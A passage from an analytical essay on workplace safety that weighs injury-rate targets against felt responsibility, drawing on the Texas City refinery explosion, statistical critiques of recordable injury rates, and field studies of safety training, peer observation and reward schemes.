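Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, looked for this randomness in 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. (TRIR, or total recordable incident rate, is the rate defined above.) They fitted statistical models to each company's past injury rates and tested how well the models predicted later ones. They concluded that the rate is 96–98% random, by which they mean that the best model predicted the observed rate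 in only 2–4% of trials.

That percentage needs some caution. Failing to predict the rate from its own history doesn't prove that the rest is pure chance, since a model that also included new equipment or inexperienced crews might do better. The figure also depends on the length of the period. The researchers found that past rates had reasonable predictive power once they had at least 100 months (more than eight years) of data. They also reported 3.26 trillion hours of data, which can't be right, because it would mean about 109 million full-time workers at ten firms. A figure in the billions would be plausible.

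Hallowell and colleagues' simpler calculations are more secure because they depend only on the arithmetic of rare events. A firm with one injury in 200,000 hours has a measured rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the firm has two injuries in its next 200,000 hours, its measured rate doubles, but chance alone could easily produce that change. They also compare a firm that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, with one that had 24 in 6 million, a rate of 0.8. Even these data aren't enough to tell which firm is safer. A company would need about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people, to measure a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way.

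A record with no injuries is easy to over-interpret. If an event has probability p in each trial, the probability that n trials pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this is about 5% when p is 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. So after n trials with no event, one can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the plant of 100 workers, a year without injuries rules out only true rates above about 3 per 100 workers. For the supervisor's crew of twenty, it rules out only rates above 15 per 100, five times the rate supposed for her kind of work. Thirty years without an explosion at a refinery rule out only an annual probability above about 10%, and even this assumes that the refinery's condition has not changed in that time.

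Hallowell and colleagues accept that injury rates can still be useful for comparing whole industries over long periods. Luck does not by itself distort anyone's work, but a supervisor who has worked carefully and still had a bad year has learned that her effort barely changes the rate. One of the few things she can reliably control is whether an injury gets recorded.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tall distillation tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. Relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers close to the unit.

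The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the case for two years. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes a company that measured safety regularly and rewarded people for it. The only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003–04 was the recordable injury rate. Managers' own contracts included measures of deaths, days off work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents. The refinery's process safety staff also tracked overdue corrective actions, equipment inspections and tests of relief valves, but those figures did not affect anyone's contract or bonus.

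Between 2002 and 2004, the refinery's injury figures improved, but the number of times a year that material escaped from its equipment rose by 52%, from 399 to 607. A 2002 study had already described the site's personal safety as excellent while warning of a possible major accident. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors in a summary that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The refinery's business plan that month warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

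A BP vice-president told the CSB that senior executives had considered intervening at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This is the strongest evidence in the case. The injury rate did not reflect the danger, and it also led people who had other warnings to believe they could wait.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up a separate inquiry led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had worked hard on personal safety, with significant success, but had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel thought this gave BP false confidence, and added that other companies had used injury rates in the same way.

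The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, a CSB investigator said that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites where these rates were high. It had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents throughout the period from 1985 to 2005.

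Many managers have assumed that small injuries and disasters share the same causes, so that reducing one reduces the other. Hallowell and colleagues trace this idea to H. W. Heinrich, an influential writer on industrial accidents, who held that minor and serious injuries occur in fixed ratios. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths at their ten companies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because deaths are rare enough that such a test could miss a real but modest link. Explosions, however, plainly have different causes from small injuries. Handrails and gloves prevent falls and cuts, while corrosion checks, working alarms and sound design prevent explosions, so a refinery can be good at preventing small injuries and bad at preventing explosions.

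Texas City also provides evidence for the argument about effort. In late 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 of the refinery's employees and interviewed 112. Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. The consultants wrote that managers were judged on personal safety while they were in post, whereas the results of poor maintenance might appear only after they had moved on. This explanation is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, and the consultants wrote it before the explosion, so it can't be a product of hindsight.

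One disaster can't establish how common the problem is, and the refinery might have exploded even if BP had never set a target for injuries. It had gone through years of deep spending cuts, and the bonus scheme gave cost far more weight than safety. The Baker Panel found that BP had failed to hold executives and refinery managers accountable for process safety. People who think accountability sustains safe practice can therefore claim Texas City as evidence for their view. On their reading, managers attended to whatever they were held accountable for, and BP held them accountable for the wrong thing.

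### Whether better indicators solve the problem

Supporters of targets reply that these problems come from injury counts and that other targets need not share them. They would judge people on leading indicators, such as inspections done and hazards fixed, and have auditors check that the work was really done. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026) presents the current version of this case. Elif Erkal of the Construction Safety Research Alliance (CSRA), the group behind Hallowell and colleagues' study, recommends high-energy control assessments, which identify hazards with enough energy to do serious harm and help managers check the controls on them. She would put these on a balanced scorecard rather than rely on any single figure. CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR* also lists a proposed injury measure based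 on severity, which would address the complaint that the usual rate treats a cut finger and a crushed hand alike.

Leading indicators do remove much of the luck from measuring safety. Suppose the supervisor's crew checks the controls on 300 jobs and finds none missing. By the rule of three, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such jobs lack a control. The crew might do that many checks in a few months. To show with the same confidence that fewer than about 1% of workers are injured each year, twenty people would have to work for 15 years without an injury. The comparison holds only if the checks are honest, the jobs are typical and missing controls lead to injuries.

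Whether leading indicators predict harm is a harder question. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge that several of their earlier studies tested leading indicators by whether they predicted the recordable injury rate, which the team now regards as almost entirely random. The earlier findings still have some value, because randomness in the outcome usually hides a real relationship rather than creating a false one. An indicator that still predicted injuries may well be measuring something useful. But a study that tries many indicators on a small number of projects will find some that succeed by chance. And an indicator that predicts cuts and sprains may not predict explosions, for the same reason that the injury rate doesn't.

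Neal and Griffin reported that safer behaviour in work groups was followed by changes in accidents. That order is some help here, but their report concerns everyday injuries. Disasters are so rare that, by the rule of three, a direct test is nearly impossible at any one site, so researchers have to rely on investigations after the event or pool data from many sites over many years.

The process safety figures at Texas City did give reason to worry. By the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only 33% of the corrective actions from its process safety investigations, and the unit that later exploded had completed 31%. But the Baker Panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, and only Texas City had a disaster on that scale. Such indicators may identify a plant in poor condition without showing whether or when it will explode.

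A leading indicator, like an injury rate, can measure the wrong thing. In 2004, staff at Texas City reported 48,000 observations of one another's behaviour under a programme that BP had just expanded. That total would have looked impressive on a scorecard, but according to the CSB, the observations did not typically cover safety systems, management or process safety.

People can also satisfy an indicator without doing the safety work it is meant to measure. The Telos consultants warned that Texas City was at high risk of a box-ticking habit, and the CSB found many examples from the period before the explosion. Staff had signed off the location of the trailers without a serious analysis of the hazard. They had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without completing them, and marked an outdated version of that procedure as current. Someone had also recorded an overfilled tower,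 the event that began the disaster, as not credible. Any score based on completed forms would have counted all of these as successes. Defenders of outcome accountability warn of this kind of ritual when they object to judging people on procedures.

Figures for corrective actions are open to the same abuse. A manager who has to close 90% of them can start with the cheap ones and leave an expensive valve replacement in the other 10%. She can also close an action by writing a new instruction when a new machine is needed. Using several indicators together makes this harder, and Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, describes research that recommends combining measures because each has its own weakness. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, every sound measure a company adds reduces the part of the work that nobody measures. But it also gives people one more figure to manage, and the work that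 remains unmeasured is likely to be the hardest to check.

Even so, BP's experience with corrective actions suggests that rewarding them did some good. In 2002 the refinery completed 95% of its process safety actions on the measure it used then, against a target of 90%. By 2004 the figure was 79%. The refinery's process safety manager said it had fallen since 2003, when BP removed the measure from the bonus formula. The bonus may not be the whole explanation, because the budget was tight and the organisation was changing in those years. Nobody recorded whether the actions completed in 2002 were good ones, either. But if the manager was right, the reward had kept people working on process safety, and they turned to other things when it was removed. That supports the critics' claim that people put their effort into what is measured, but it is also a reason to measure process safety rather than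 give up targets.

Audits are harder to satisfy with paperwork, because an outsider can inspect the equipment. BP's auditors did this reasonably well in 2003, when they reported that the refinery's equipment was in poor condition, that nobody intervened when safety actions were overdue, and that training was inadequate in most areas. The site's leader was disappointed, because many of the problems had come up before. A 2004 assessment found that managers made little use of audit results when setting the refinery's goals. Reports of problems also became milder as they were passed up the company. A report to BP's chief executive on risks in 2004 described real progress in safety and omitted the refinery's three major accidents and three deaths that year.

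The auditors had little power to make anyone act on what they found. The refinery's process safety staff were in a similar position, although their jobs were separated much as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. There were only five of them, a manager and four coordinators, for a site that made 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year, and they no longer reported to senior refinery executives. Giving hard-to-measure work to people without a production target keeps production from distracting them, but they still need someone above them who is accountable for the repairs.

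## The view that lasting practice comes from felt responsibility

A factory supervisor may look after safety because the plant manager will ask about it, or because she feels responsible for it herself. People who emphasise felt responsibility expect the second motive to last longer, because the manager may leave, lose interest or be preoccupied with a rush order. A supervisor who knows why the power has to be off before a repair, and who thinks of her crew's safety as her own job, will make sure it is off even when the manager doesn't ask.

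Targets can weaken both an employee's understanding of safety and her sense of ownership of it. She can see from the monthly figure whether the plant manager will be satisfied, but not why anyone got hurt. If he picks the measure, sets the level and decides the consequences, she may come to see safety as his project and have little reason to keep working on it once he stops asking.

On this view, organisations should spend less effort on checking people and more on teaching them and giving them a say. The evidence is mixed, and some of the best comes from schemes that still held people accountable.

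### Motives from outside and from within

The psychological argument usually rests on Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people absorb the rules and values around them to different degrees. Someone with controlled motivation follows a rule to earn a reward or avoid trouble, while someone with autonomous motivation follows it because she agrees with it. The theory also holds that people need to feel competent, connected to others and free to choose, and that rewards and threats make them feel less free.

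Li and colleagues class felt accountability as controlled motivation, so they predicted that it would make people work harder but also wear them out. Their survey of Chinese office workers loosely fits this prediction. Felt accountability accounted for about 2% of the variation in task performance (r = .15) and 5% of the variation in emotional exhaustion (r = .22). It correlated more strongly with feeling overloaded (r = .44), and overloaded employees rated their own performance lower.

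One result doesn't fit the theory well. Li and colleagues also measured obsessive passion, a drive to work that people feel they can't control. In the theory, this drive comes from outside pressure, but employees with more of it reported less exhaustion (−.23). Li and colleagues suggest that immersing oneself in work may ease worry about the future in a very competitive economy.

The survey is also weak evidence that felt responsibility would do better. Li and colleagues left out the matching questions about harmonious passion, the freely chosen kind, so they couldn't compare the two. Their eight-statement scale appears to be the one Hall and colleagues think mainly measures felt responsibility. If so, the exhaustion may have come from caring about the work as much as from being judged on it. The survey covered only about four weeks and didn't ask about safety.

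### When having to explain oneself improves thinking

Accountability doesn't always make people passive. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on how people think when they expect to have to justify their judgments, and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. The table applies four of these conditions to the supervisor's monthly review.

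| Condition for careful thinking | What people tend to do otherwise | The monthly injury review |
|---|---|---|
| They don't know what the questioner wants to hear | Adopt the questioner's opinion | Everyone knows that the plant manager wants zero injuries |
| They must explain how they decided, rather than how things turned out | Defend a choice that is going badly | He looks at the injury count |
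| They know before they decide that they will have to explain | Look for reasons why they were right | She knows the review is coming, but he asks about a particular decision only after an injury |
| They think the questioner has a right to ask | Resent the question or comply only on the surface | This depends on whether she thinks he understands the work |

Lerner and Tetlock add that the questioner should be reasonably well informed and care about accuracy. An injury review does not meet several of these conditions, so it is likely to produce conformity or self-defence. The plant manager might do better to ask the supervisor to talk him through a repair planned for next week, without first saying how he himself would do it.

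These conditions come mostly from short laboratory tasks, which can't show whether better thinking lasts for a year. Tetlock himself later joined Patil and Vieider in doubting that the benefits of process accountability carry over to workplaces with written procedures. When the safe method is well established, as with switching off the power, a crew that conforms to it will be safer than one that rethinks it each time. Careful thinking matters more when no procedure covers the case, as when a machine that passed its inspection makes an unfamiliar noise.

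### Answering to workmates

At a Swedish paper mill with close to 200 employees, workers resisted a safety programme that their union supported. A new managing director arrived in 2015, set a goal of zero accidents and announced that safety came before production. Until then, one supervisor recalled, a worker could get a pat on the shoulder for climbing a railing to finish a job in ten minutes that might have taken two hours. The programme introduced training, ten safety rules on billboards, yellow lines marking the walkways, and about ten coaches who watched their colleagues work.

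Arbin, Frostenson and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining workers' resistance against a health and safety programme*, interviewed nine people at the mill and talked informally with six more. Workers had treated the first coaches like police, and superiors had appointed some coaches who didn't want the job. In 2018 the mill relaunched the programme with gentler coaching and with training where workers could speak without managers in the room. Most people preferred this, and mechanics felt less hurried over repairs. But some workers kept ignoring the rules and leaving small injuries out of the reporting system.

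Arbin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing accountability to superiors from accountability to workmates. The programme made workers answer to managers, but the workers cared more about what their workmates thought. A supervisor of 17 mechanics said a scratched finger "belongs to the profession" and that he had filed perhaps one or two reports. Colleagues could read the reports, so anyone who reported a trivial injury risked ridicule. Workers also thought some rules came from people who didn't know the job. One operator said a new fence could force him into a more dangerous position to reach what he needed.

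The operator's complaint supports giving workers a say, since they might have pointed out the problem before anyone built the fence. But the mill fits poorly with the view that felt responsibility makes safe practice last. Its workers already felt strong ownership of their work and talked about safety with each other every day, yet their idea of good work included putting up with injuries and taking short cuts. Managers had encouraged the short cuts before 2015 by pressing for fast repairs, but some workers kept taking them after management changed its priorities. A sense of ownership can therefore preserve unsafe practices as well as safe ones. The clearest improvement, more time for repairs, followed management's change of priorities.

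Workmates can also hold someone accountable by the definition used here, because ridicule is a penalty. The workers at the mill had two audiences that wanted different things, and they usually went along with the closer one, their workmates. It is hard to say how common this was, because the health and safety manager and a union representative, who both supported the programme, chose the formal interviewees, and Arbin and colleagues didn't count unsafe acts or injuries. Their study also ended less than a year after the relaunch, which is early to judge habits formed over a working life.

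### What people keep from safety training

Someone can feel responsible for safety without knowing the safe method. Researchers use "transfer of training" to mean whether people apply what they learned on a course at work and keep doing so. *The transfer of safety training* (Freitas, 2018) reports that the Portuguese government spent about €31 million on training civil servants in 2014, and that health and safety took up 36% of the hours. But few companies check whether staff use their training, so they seldom hold trainees or trainers accountable for it.

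There is little research on how long safety knowledge lasts. *The effectiveness of training in promoting a positive OSH culture* (Clarke and Flitcroft, 2013) cites a review of 80 training evaluations, more than half of which measured the effects less than three months after the training. Another review it cites found that most evaluations measured only whether trainees liked the course, while 32% measured learning and 9% measured behaviour.

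Clarke and Flitcroft followed ten companies in north-west England for two years. They designed training for each company's needs and surveyed staff before it and again about one and two years later. Recorded minor injuries fell by 22% on average. Employees' motivation to work safely and their safety participation rose, and compliance rose slightly from an already high level. Opinions about safety at the company improved mainly in the first year, and behaviour mainly in the second. Safety knowledge did not change significantly.

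This appears to support only half of the case for felt responsibility, because people seem to have cared more and volunteered more without knowing more. However, Clarke and Flitcroft measured knowledge by asking employees whether they agreed that, for example, they knew what equipment to use. People who already think they know this can't rate themselves much higher after a course, and a good course may lower their ratings by showing them what they didn't know. A test of their knowledge might have given a different result.

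The study also can't show how long the effects of one course last, because the companies revised the training and ran it again at about month 15. It didn't include similar companies without the training, and it took place during an economic downturn, when a fall in orders could have reduced injuries anyway. Nine of the 19 companies that first agreed to take part dropped out after the first survey, and those that stayed may have been more committed to safety.

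One survey bears directly on whether it helps to hold people to account for using their training. Freitas, Silva and Santos (2019), in *Safety Training Transfer*, collected data at two points from 203 manual workers at four city councils who had taken a basic safety course. Workers used the training more when supervisors, workmates and safety staff responded to their safety behaviour, and felt responsibility statistically explained this link. This suggests that people feel responsible partly because others take notice, which makes it hard to treat responsibility as an alternative to accountability.

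Sanctions from supervisors made workers with high felt responsibility more likely to use the training and workers with low felt responsibility less likely to use it. One reading is that penalties encourage people who already care and discourage those who don't. If so, managers can't rely on penalties to make careless workers careful.

But in this field "sanctions" can mean a penalty for failing to use the training. In the Learning Transfer System Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, it means a supervisor's negative reaction when someone does use it. Under the second meaning, the finding would be that responsible workers keep using the training when their supervisor disapproves and others give up, which would be good evidence that felt responsibility sustains practice. Freitas and colleagues' summary of their results fits either meaning. The study had 203 workers and no random assignment,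 so it would be unwise to base a policy on either reading.

### A letter and twenty pamphlets

A much larger experiment tested whether managers and workers could improve safety by treating it as a joint task. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports a trial with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms in Chile, averaging 14 workers each. All belonged to the Chilean Safety Association, a non-profit that insures firms against work accidents and advises them on prevention. Its experts visited each firm once a year, then sent the manager a safety plan of 30 to 40 pages in legalistic language.

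In 2013 the researchers randomly chose about 5,000 of the firms and sent each manager a letter about teamwork, along with 20 pamphlets to share with the workers. The pamphlets said that an expert had visited and that the manager had a safety plan. They also named up to three of the firm's main risks and said where to find advice and courses. The association set no target for using the pamphlets and offered no reward.

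Before the experiment, firms had 4.8 accidents a year per 100 workers. Over the next 6, 12 and 15 months, the chosen firms had 0.6 to 0.8 fewer than the others, a reduction of 12.5–16.7%. The average accident also led to about 1.3 to 1.5 fewer lost working days over the 12 and 15 months, compared with 16 before. This makes it less likely that workers had simply stopped reporting minor injuries, which would have raised the average.

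That is a large effect for a letter, perhaps implausibly large. In a follow-up survey of firms that should have received the package, 44% remembered it, and 84% of those said they had handed out the pamphlets. If only those firms (about 37%) benefited, their accidents must have fallen by roughly 40%. The true effect could be smaller, since the 95% confidence interval for the 12-month result runs from almost no reduction to about a quarter.

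It is also unclear how the pamphlets worked. The researchers estimate that extra training explains nearly half of the fall in accidents. But the chosen firms took only about 0.17 more courses a year per 100 workers, which is fewer than four extra trainees even with 20 people on each course. At the average accident rate, four people would have about 0.2 accidents a year in total, so preventing all of those accidents would explain only about a quarter to a third of the fall. The rest must come from something else, unless the training went to unusually dangerous firms or trainees also made their workmates safer.

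The researchers also emailed some managers about safety at their firm or in their industry. One version compared the firm's accident rate with its industry's average. The emails had no effect by themselves, although managers opened only 24% of them. The letter and pamphlets reduced accidents only in firms whose managers also received an email. They also seemed to work only where each supervisor had few workers or where few workers left. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory, but the findings would make sense if joint responsibility depends on people who know the problem and expect to keep working together.

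The experiment is good evidence that safety can improve without a new target. It doesn't show that responsibility works without accountability, because every firm in the trial paid an insurance premium that could rise with its accident record. The pamphlets also let workers hold their manager to account, because they now knew he had a safety plan and could ask what had become of it.

In a related experiment, Boudreau (2024) randomly varied whether factories came under pressure from an outside body to run the joint safety committees of managers and workers that the law required. This enforcement made managers share responsibility for safety. It improved compliance with safety rules and reduced visits to on-site clinics, apparently because the committees communicated better.

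### Volunteers with their own list of workmates

Another difficulty with joint ownership is that everyone can leave the work to someone else. In *The Breakdown and Recovery of Cooperation in Large Groups*, Brahm, Loch and Riquelme studied a programme that relies on volunteers. DEKRA, a safety consultancy, starts the programme with 8 to 12 front-line workers at a site. With a colleague's permission, they watch the colleague work for 10 to 20 minutes and talk over any risks they see. They never record the colleague's name. These first volunteers then recruit others.

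At 88 sites with about 245 workers each, the number of active volunteers grew from about 10 to 50 over three years. By the end of the first year, accidents had fallen by roughly a quarter, from an average of 1.34 a month to about 1.01. The programme seemed to work best with about 10 to 20 volunteers. If each volunteer did the same modest amount, accidents fell by 20% at sites where 4–8% of the workers were volunteers and hardly at all where more than 21% were, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

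Volunteers who joined later made fewer observations and dropped out sooner. In the first year, the earliest fifth made about seven observations a month and the latest fifth about half as many. Brahm and colleagues suspect that the first volunteers earned most of the credit with managers and workmates. Another possibility is that the keenest people joined first, in which case a larger group would contain more half-hearted members even if nobody's motives had changed.

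To see whether more structure would help, Brahm and colleagues ran an experiment in four Chilean home-improvement stores in 2017 and 2018. In each store, they randomly gave half of the first volunteers a fixed list of about 25 workers to observe. The other volunteers could observe anyone not on those lists. The lists were meant to make repeated meetings more likely. A volunteer who makes 5 observations a month among 200 workers has a 2.5% chance (5 ÷ 200) of observing a particular worker that month. With a list of 20 workers, the chance is 25%.

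Two stores also gave the groups numbers and listed their members by name in a letter to the workers. Two stores posted a monthly ranking of volunteers by number of observations. One store did both and one did neither. The table shows the sum of Brahm and colleagues' estimates of how the lists changed the number of observations each month, compared with an average of about five.

| Store | Added to the lists | All volunteers | Later recruits only |
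|---|---|---|---|
| Antofagasta | Nothing | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Huechuraba | Public ranking | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Temuco | Named groups | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| La Reina | Named groups and public ranking | −1.3 | −0.7 |

Brahm and colleagues conclude that structure restores cooperation. This was true in the store with lists alone and among later recruits in the store with a ranking, but across all four stores the gains and losses roughly cancel. There were only two stores of each kind, so something else about Temuco and La Reina could explain their poor results. The finding on accidents is weaker still, because workers on the lists had fewer accidents only after Brahm and colleagues adjusted for the effect of the named groups, and the experiment was too small to measure accidents reliably.

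Interviews suggest why the named groups may have failed. DEKRA had promised workers that there would be no spying, naming or blaming, and a letter with their names on it seemed to break that promise. Relations at the company were already tense after a strike in late 2016. Workers feared that volunteers would inform on them, so they became less willing to take part. Workers at the paper mill had been suspicious of the first coaches for the same reason.

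### Responsibility with or without accountability

The store experiment favours clearly assigned responsibility. The volunteers with lists had chosen to join but hadn't chosen their workers. Each list gave a volunteer particular workers to look after, and some volunteers said they came to care more about helping them. Workers described the same arrangement in terms closer to accountability. One said that with the same person coming back each time, "you cannot hide". Another compared it to advice from a father, whom you will have to face again.

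The first volunteers also met every month and often discussed how many observations each had made. Those without a list who ranked in the lower half made about two more observations the next month. Those with a list didn't respond to a low ranking. In interviews, the volunteers with a list said they felt responsible for their own group and no longer shared the job with the others. This suggests that pressure from colleagues raises effort when a task is shared, and that people need less of it once part of the task is clearly theirs. Nobody randomly assigned the low rankings, though, so this result is less secure than one from a direct experiment.

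For the factory, this would mean giving each crew member a particular machine or a few workmates to look after, and having the supervisor regularly ask what they have found. She shouldn't use the answers to blame anyone, or people will stop telling her. Zohar and Polachek's private feedback to supervisors similarly gave them regular attention without threatening them.

None of these studies showed that felt responsibility sustains safety practice once accountability is removed. DEKRA's programme comes closest, because the consultant leaves after a year. In the third year, active volunteers made about 4.8 observations a month, compared with 5.3 in the first. But the programme also gives each site one worker who runs it full-time and reports directly to the site manager, so some accountability may have continued after the consultant left.

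## Whether safe behaviour lasts when checking or reward stops

People who favour accountability don't claim that safe practice will outlast it, so they would expect a relapse if the plant manager stopped his monthly reviews. Those who emphasise felt responsibility expect the same relapse in a crew that worked safely only because he asked, but they think a crew that has made the practice its own will keep working safely.

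Few researchers have looked at whether safe behaviour lasts when checking or reward stops. Boyce and Geller (2001), in *Applied Behavior Analysis and Occupational Safety*, searched for studies from 1974 to 1996 that tried to change safety behaviour. Of the 29 studies from industry, 19 gave no figures for the period after the programme ended.

Published studies may make safe habits look more fragile than they are. A reversal design shows that a programme worked only if behaviour gets worse when the programme stops, so Boyce and Geller think journals may have rejected studies in which behaviour stayed good.

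### Two plants that stopped the feedback

The sharpest relapse was in a bakery, where Komaki, Barwick and Scott (1978) observed workers in two departments for 25 weeks for *A behavioral approach to occupational safety*. They explained and demonstrated safe practices, then gave frequent feedback, starting at different times in the two departments. Safety scores rose from 70% to 96% in one department and from 78% to 99% in the other, then fell to 71% and 72% when the feedback stopped.

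The workers became less safe when nobody told them how they were doing any more. The observations continued after the feedback stopped, so being watched was not enough to keep them safe. Knowledge alone was not enough either, since they can hardly have forgotten safe methods they had been using almost perfectly a few weeks before. The company later ran the programme itself, and its injury rate kept falling.

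Nearly the opposite happened at a British paper mill with about 500 staff. *Exploratory Analyses of the Effects of Managerial Support and Feedback Consequences* (Cooper, 2006) followed 55 work groups there for 70 weeks. The groups helped choose the safe acts on their checklists and set their own goals. A volunteer from each group watched the others for 15 to 30 minutes a day, and the group discussed its scores every week. Between rounds of the programme, all feedback stopped for four weeks while the volunteers kept observing.

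| Period at the paper mill | Length | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 4 weeks | 49.3% |
| Feedback and goals | 21 weeks | 70.6% |
| No feedback | 4 weeks | 68% |
| Feedback and goals | 18 weeks | 77.9% |
| No feedback | 4 weeks | 75.75% |
| Feedback and goals | 19 weeks | 83.7% |

On these averages, the crews kept about nine-tenths of their improvement each time the feedback stopped. The true drop was probably larger, because the averages include the early weeks of each round, when scores were still climbing. But between rounds the mill also replaced checklist acts that a crew had mastered with ones it still got wrong, which would have lowered the later scores and made the drop look larger than it was. The sizes of these two effects are unknown.

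A bigger limitation is that the mill paused the programme rather than ending it. Workers knew the feedback would resume in five weeks, and a workmate with a checklist still came round every day. Interest also seemed to flag while the programme was running. The volunteers completed 88% of their planned observations in the first round and about 76–77% in the later two.

Even so, the bakery's workers lost all their gains in safe behaviour within weeks, and the mill's did not. Boyce and Geller noticed that researchers had delivered the feedback in the programmes whose effects faded, including the bakery's. People who worked at the site had delivered it in every programme whose effects lasted.

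This pattern fits the idea that people keep up a practice they helped to design, but accountability explains it just as well. Once researchers leave, nobody at the site has to care what they thought, but a workmate who has spent five months pointing out unsafe acts is still there.

In one study in the review, drivers at two pizza shops promised to wear their seat belts, and the cooks and dispatchers reminded them as they left. For up to 11 weeks after the programme formally ended, belt use stayed 68% above its original level at one shop and 200% above it at the other. Boyce and Geller suggest that the drivers were avoiding a telling-off from the shop staff. If so, the drivers were still accountable after the programme ended.

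Lasting changes in behaviour also don't guarantee lasting reductions in harm. Yearly injuries at the paper mill fell by about 45%, but the correlation between safety scores and injuries across four-week periods was −.016, practically zero. Cooper and his colleagues had found a similar result in 1994 at a three-shift factory with about 540 staff. They trained 48 observers, set goals with the workers in each of 14 departments and posted weekly charts. Safety scores improved and accidents fell, but the two were not statistically related. The mill's data cover fewer than 20 four-week periods, so a real link could easily go undetected. It is also possible that something else brought the injuries down.

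### What remains after some months

Boyce and Geller count a change as maintained if behaviour is still visibly or statistically better than at the start at least two weeks after the programme ends. By that standard, 15 of the 22 programmes they sort by type had some lasting effect. But the standard is easy to meet. A crew that went from 70% to 96% safe behaviour and then fell back to 78% could pass, despite losing more than two-thirds of its gain. They also describe one seat-belt programme as a failure in the text and as a four-week success in the appendix.

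More than half of the programmes concerned seat belts, and Geller wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 22. Fastening a belt takes a second, so people need little reason to keep doing it after a programme ends. The results are therefore a weaker guide to tasks that take more effort, such as closing the doors at the dairy.

Gains in seat belt use can also fade after a reward ends. A munitions plant with 3,023 employees ran a lottery for people who wore their belts. Three months after the lottery ended, belt use was still 150% above its original level, but after ten months it was 75% above. There are no later figures, so it is unclear whether the decline stopped.

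Boyce and Geller conclude that rewards just large enough to get people started lead to more lasting change than larger ones. The prize lotteries with lasting effects mostly covered larger workforces, so each person had a smaller chance of winning. One explanation is that people who wear a seat belt for a small chance of a prize come to think of wearing it as their own choice. Boyce and Geller prefer the explanation that people who rarely win can't easily tell when the rewards have stopped. If they are right, the practice should fade as people find out. The decline at the munitions plant is consistent with this, but also with people simply forgetting.

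The best evidence that a safety practice can continue after a programme ends comes from a metal plant where workers disliked wearing ear protectors. *Implementing The Behaviour-Based Approach* (Cooper, 1994) describes how behavioural scientists tested workers' hearing and told them each day how much they had temporarily lost by working without protection. Use of ear protectors rose from 30–50% to 80–90% after five months. About 65% of the employees left over the same period, so by the end two-thirds of the department had never taken part in the feedback, yet use had kept rising.

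Boyce and Geller, apparently describing the same study, report that the improvement continued for five months after the feedback ended. The newcomers must have learned the practice from their colleagues, as they should in a good safety climate. In another department, managers gave lectures, put up posters and then suspended people without pay, but use never rose above 10%. Nobody assigned the departments at random, so the contrast may exaggerate the difference between the methods.

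The feedback in this plant showed workers that they were being harmed that same day, whereas most people who skip a precaution see no harm at all. Someone who has learned this has a reason to wear ear protectors whether or not anyone asks. A reward such as a manager's approval gives a reason only while it continues. Few hazards can be demonstrated this way, however. For example, no test at the end of a shift can show a worker the injury he might have had from doing a repair with the power on.

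However, earplug use stayed high after one reward scheme ended. Supervisors handed out tokens for six weeks, and each token was worth more when more of the workforce wore earplugs. Six months after the tokens stopped, use was still 36% above its original level in one department and 63% above it in the other, no lower than during the scheme. The workers had designed the scheme, which may have given them a sense of ownership. They may also have got used to earplugs, which feel less uncomfortable after a few weeks. A temporary reward can create a lasting habit if the main obstacle is getting started.

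### Programmes that never stopped

The longest record comes from two American open-pit mines whose managers kept the rewards going. Fox, Hopkins and Anger's *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance* describes a scheme that began at a uranium mine in Wyoming in 1972 and at a coal mine in Arizona in 1975. Each month, workers who had avoided any injury that needed a doctor or time off received trading stamps, which they could exchange for goods in shops. They received more if everyone else under the same supervisor had avoided injury too. A worker could lose up to six months of stamps for having a serious injury or causing expensive damage to equipment.

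| Result | Uranium mine | Coal mine |
|---|---|---|
| Years of rewards covered | 12 | 11 |
| Days lost to injury, as a share of the earlier level | about 11% | about 2% |
| Injuries causing lost time, as a share of the earlier level | about 15% | about 32% |
| Yearly cost of accidents and injuries, before and during the scheme (1970 dollars) | $294,000 → $29,000 | $367,696 → $38,972 |
| Savings for each dollar spent on stamps | $18–28 | $13–21 |

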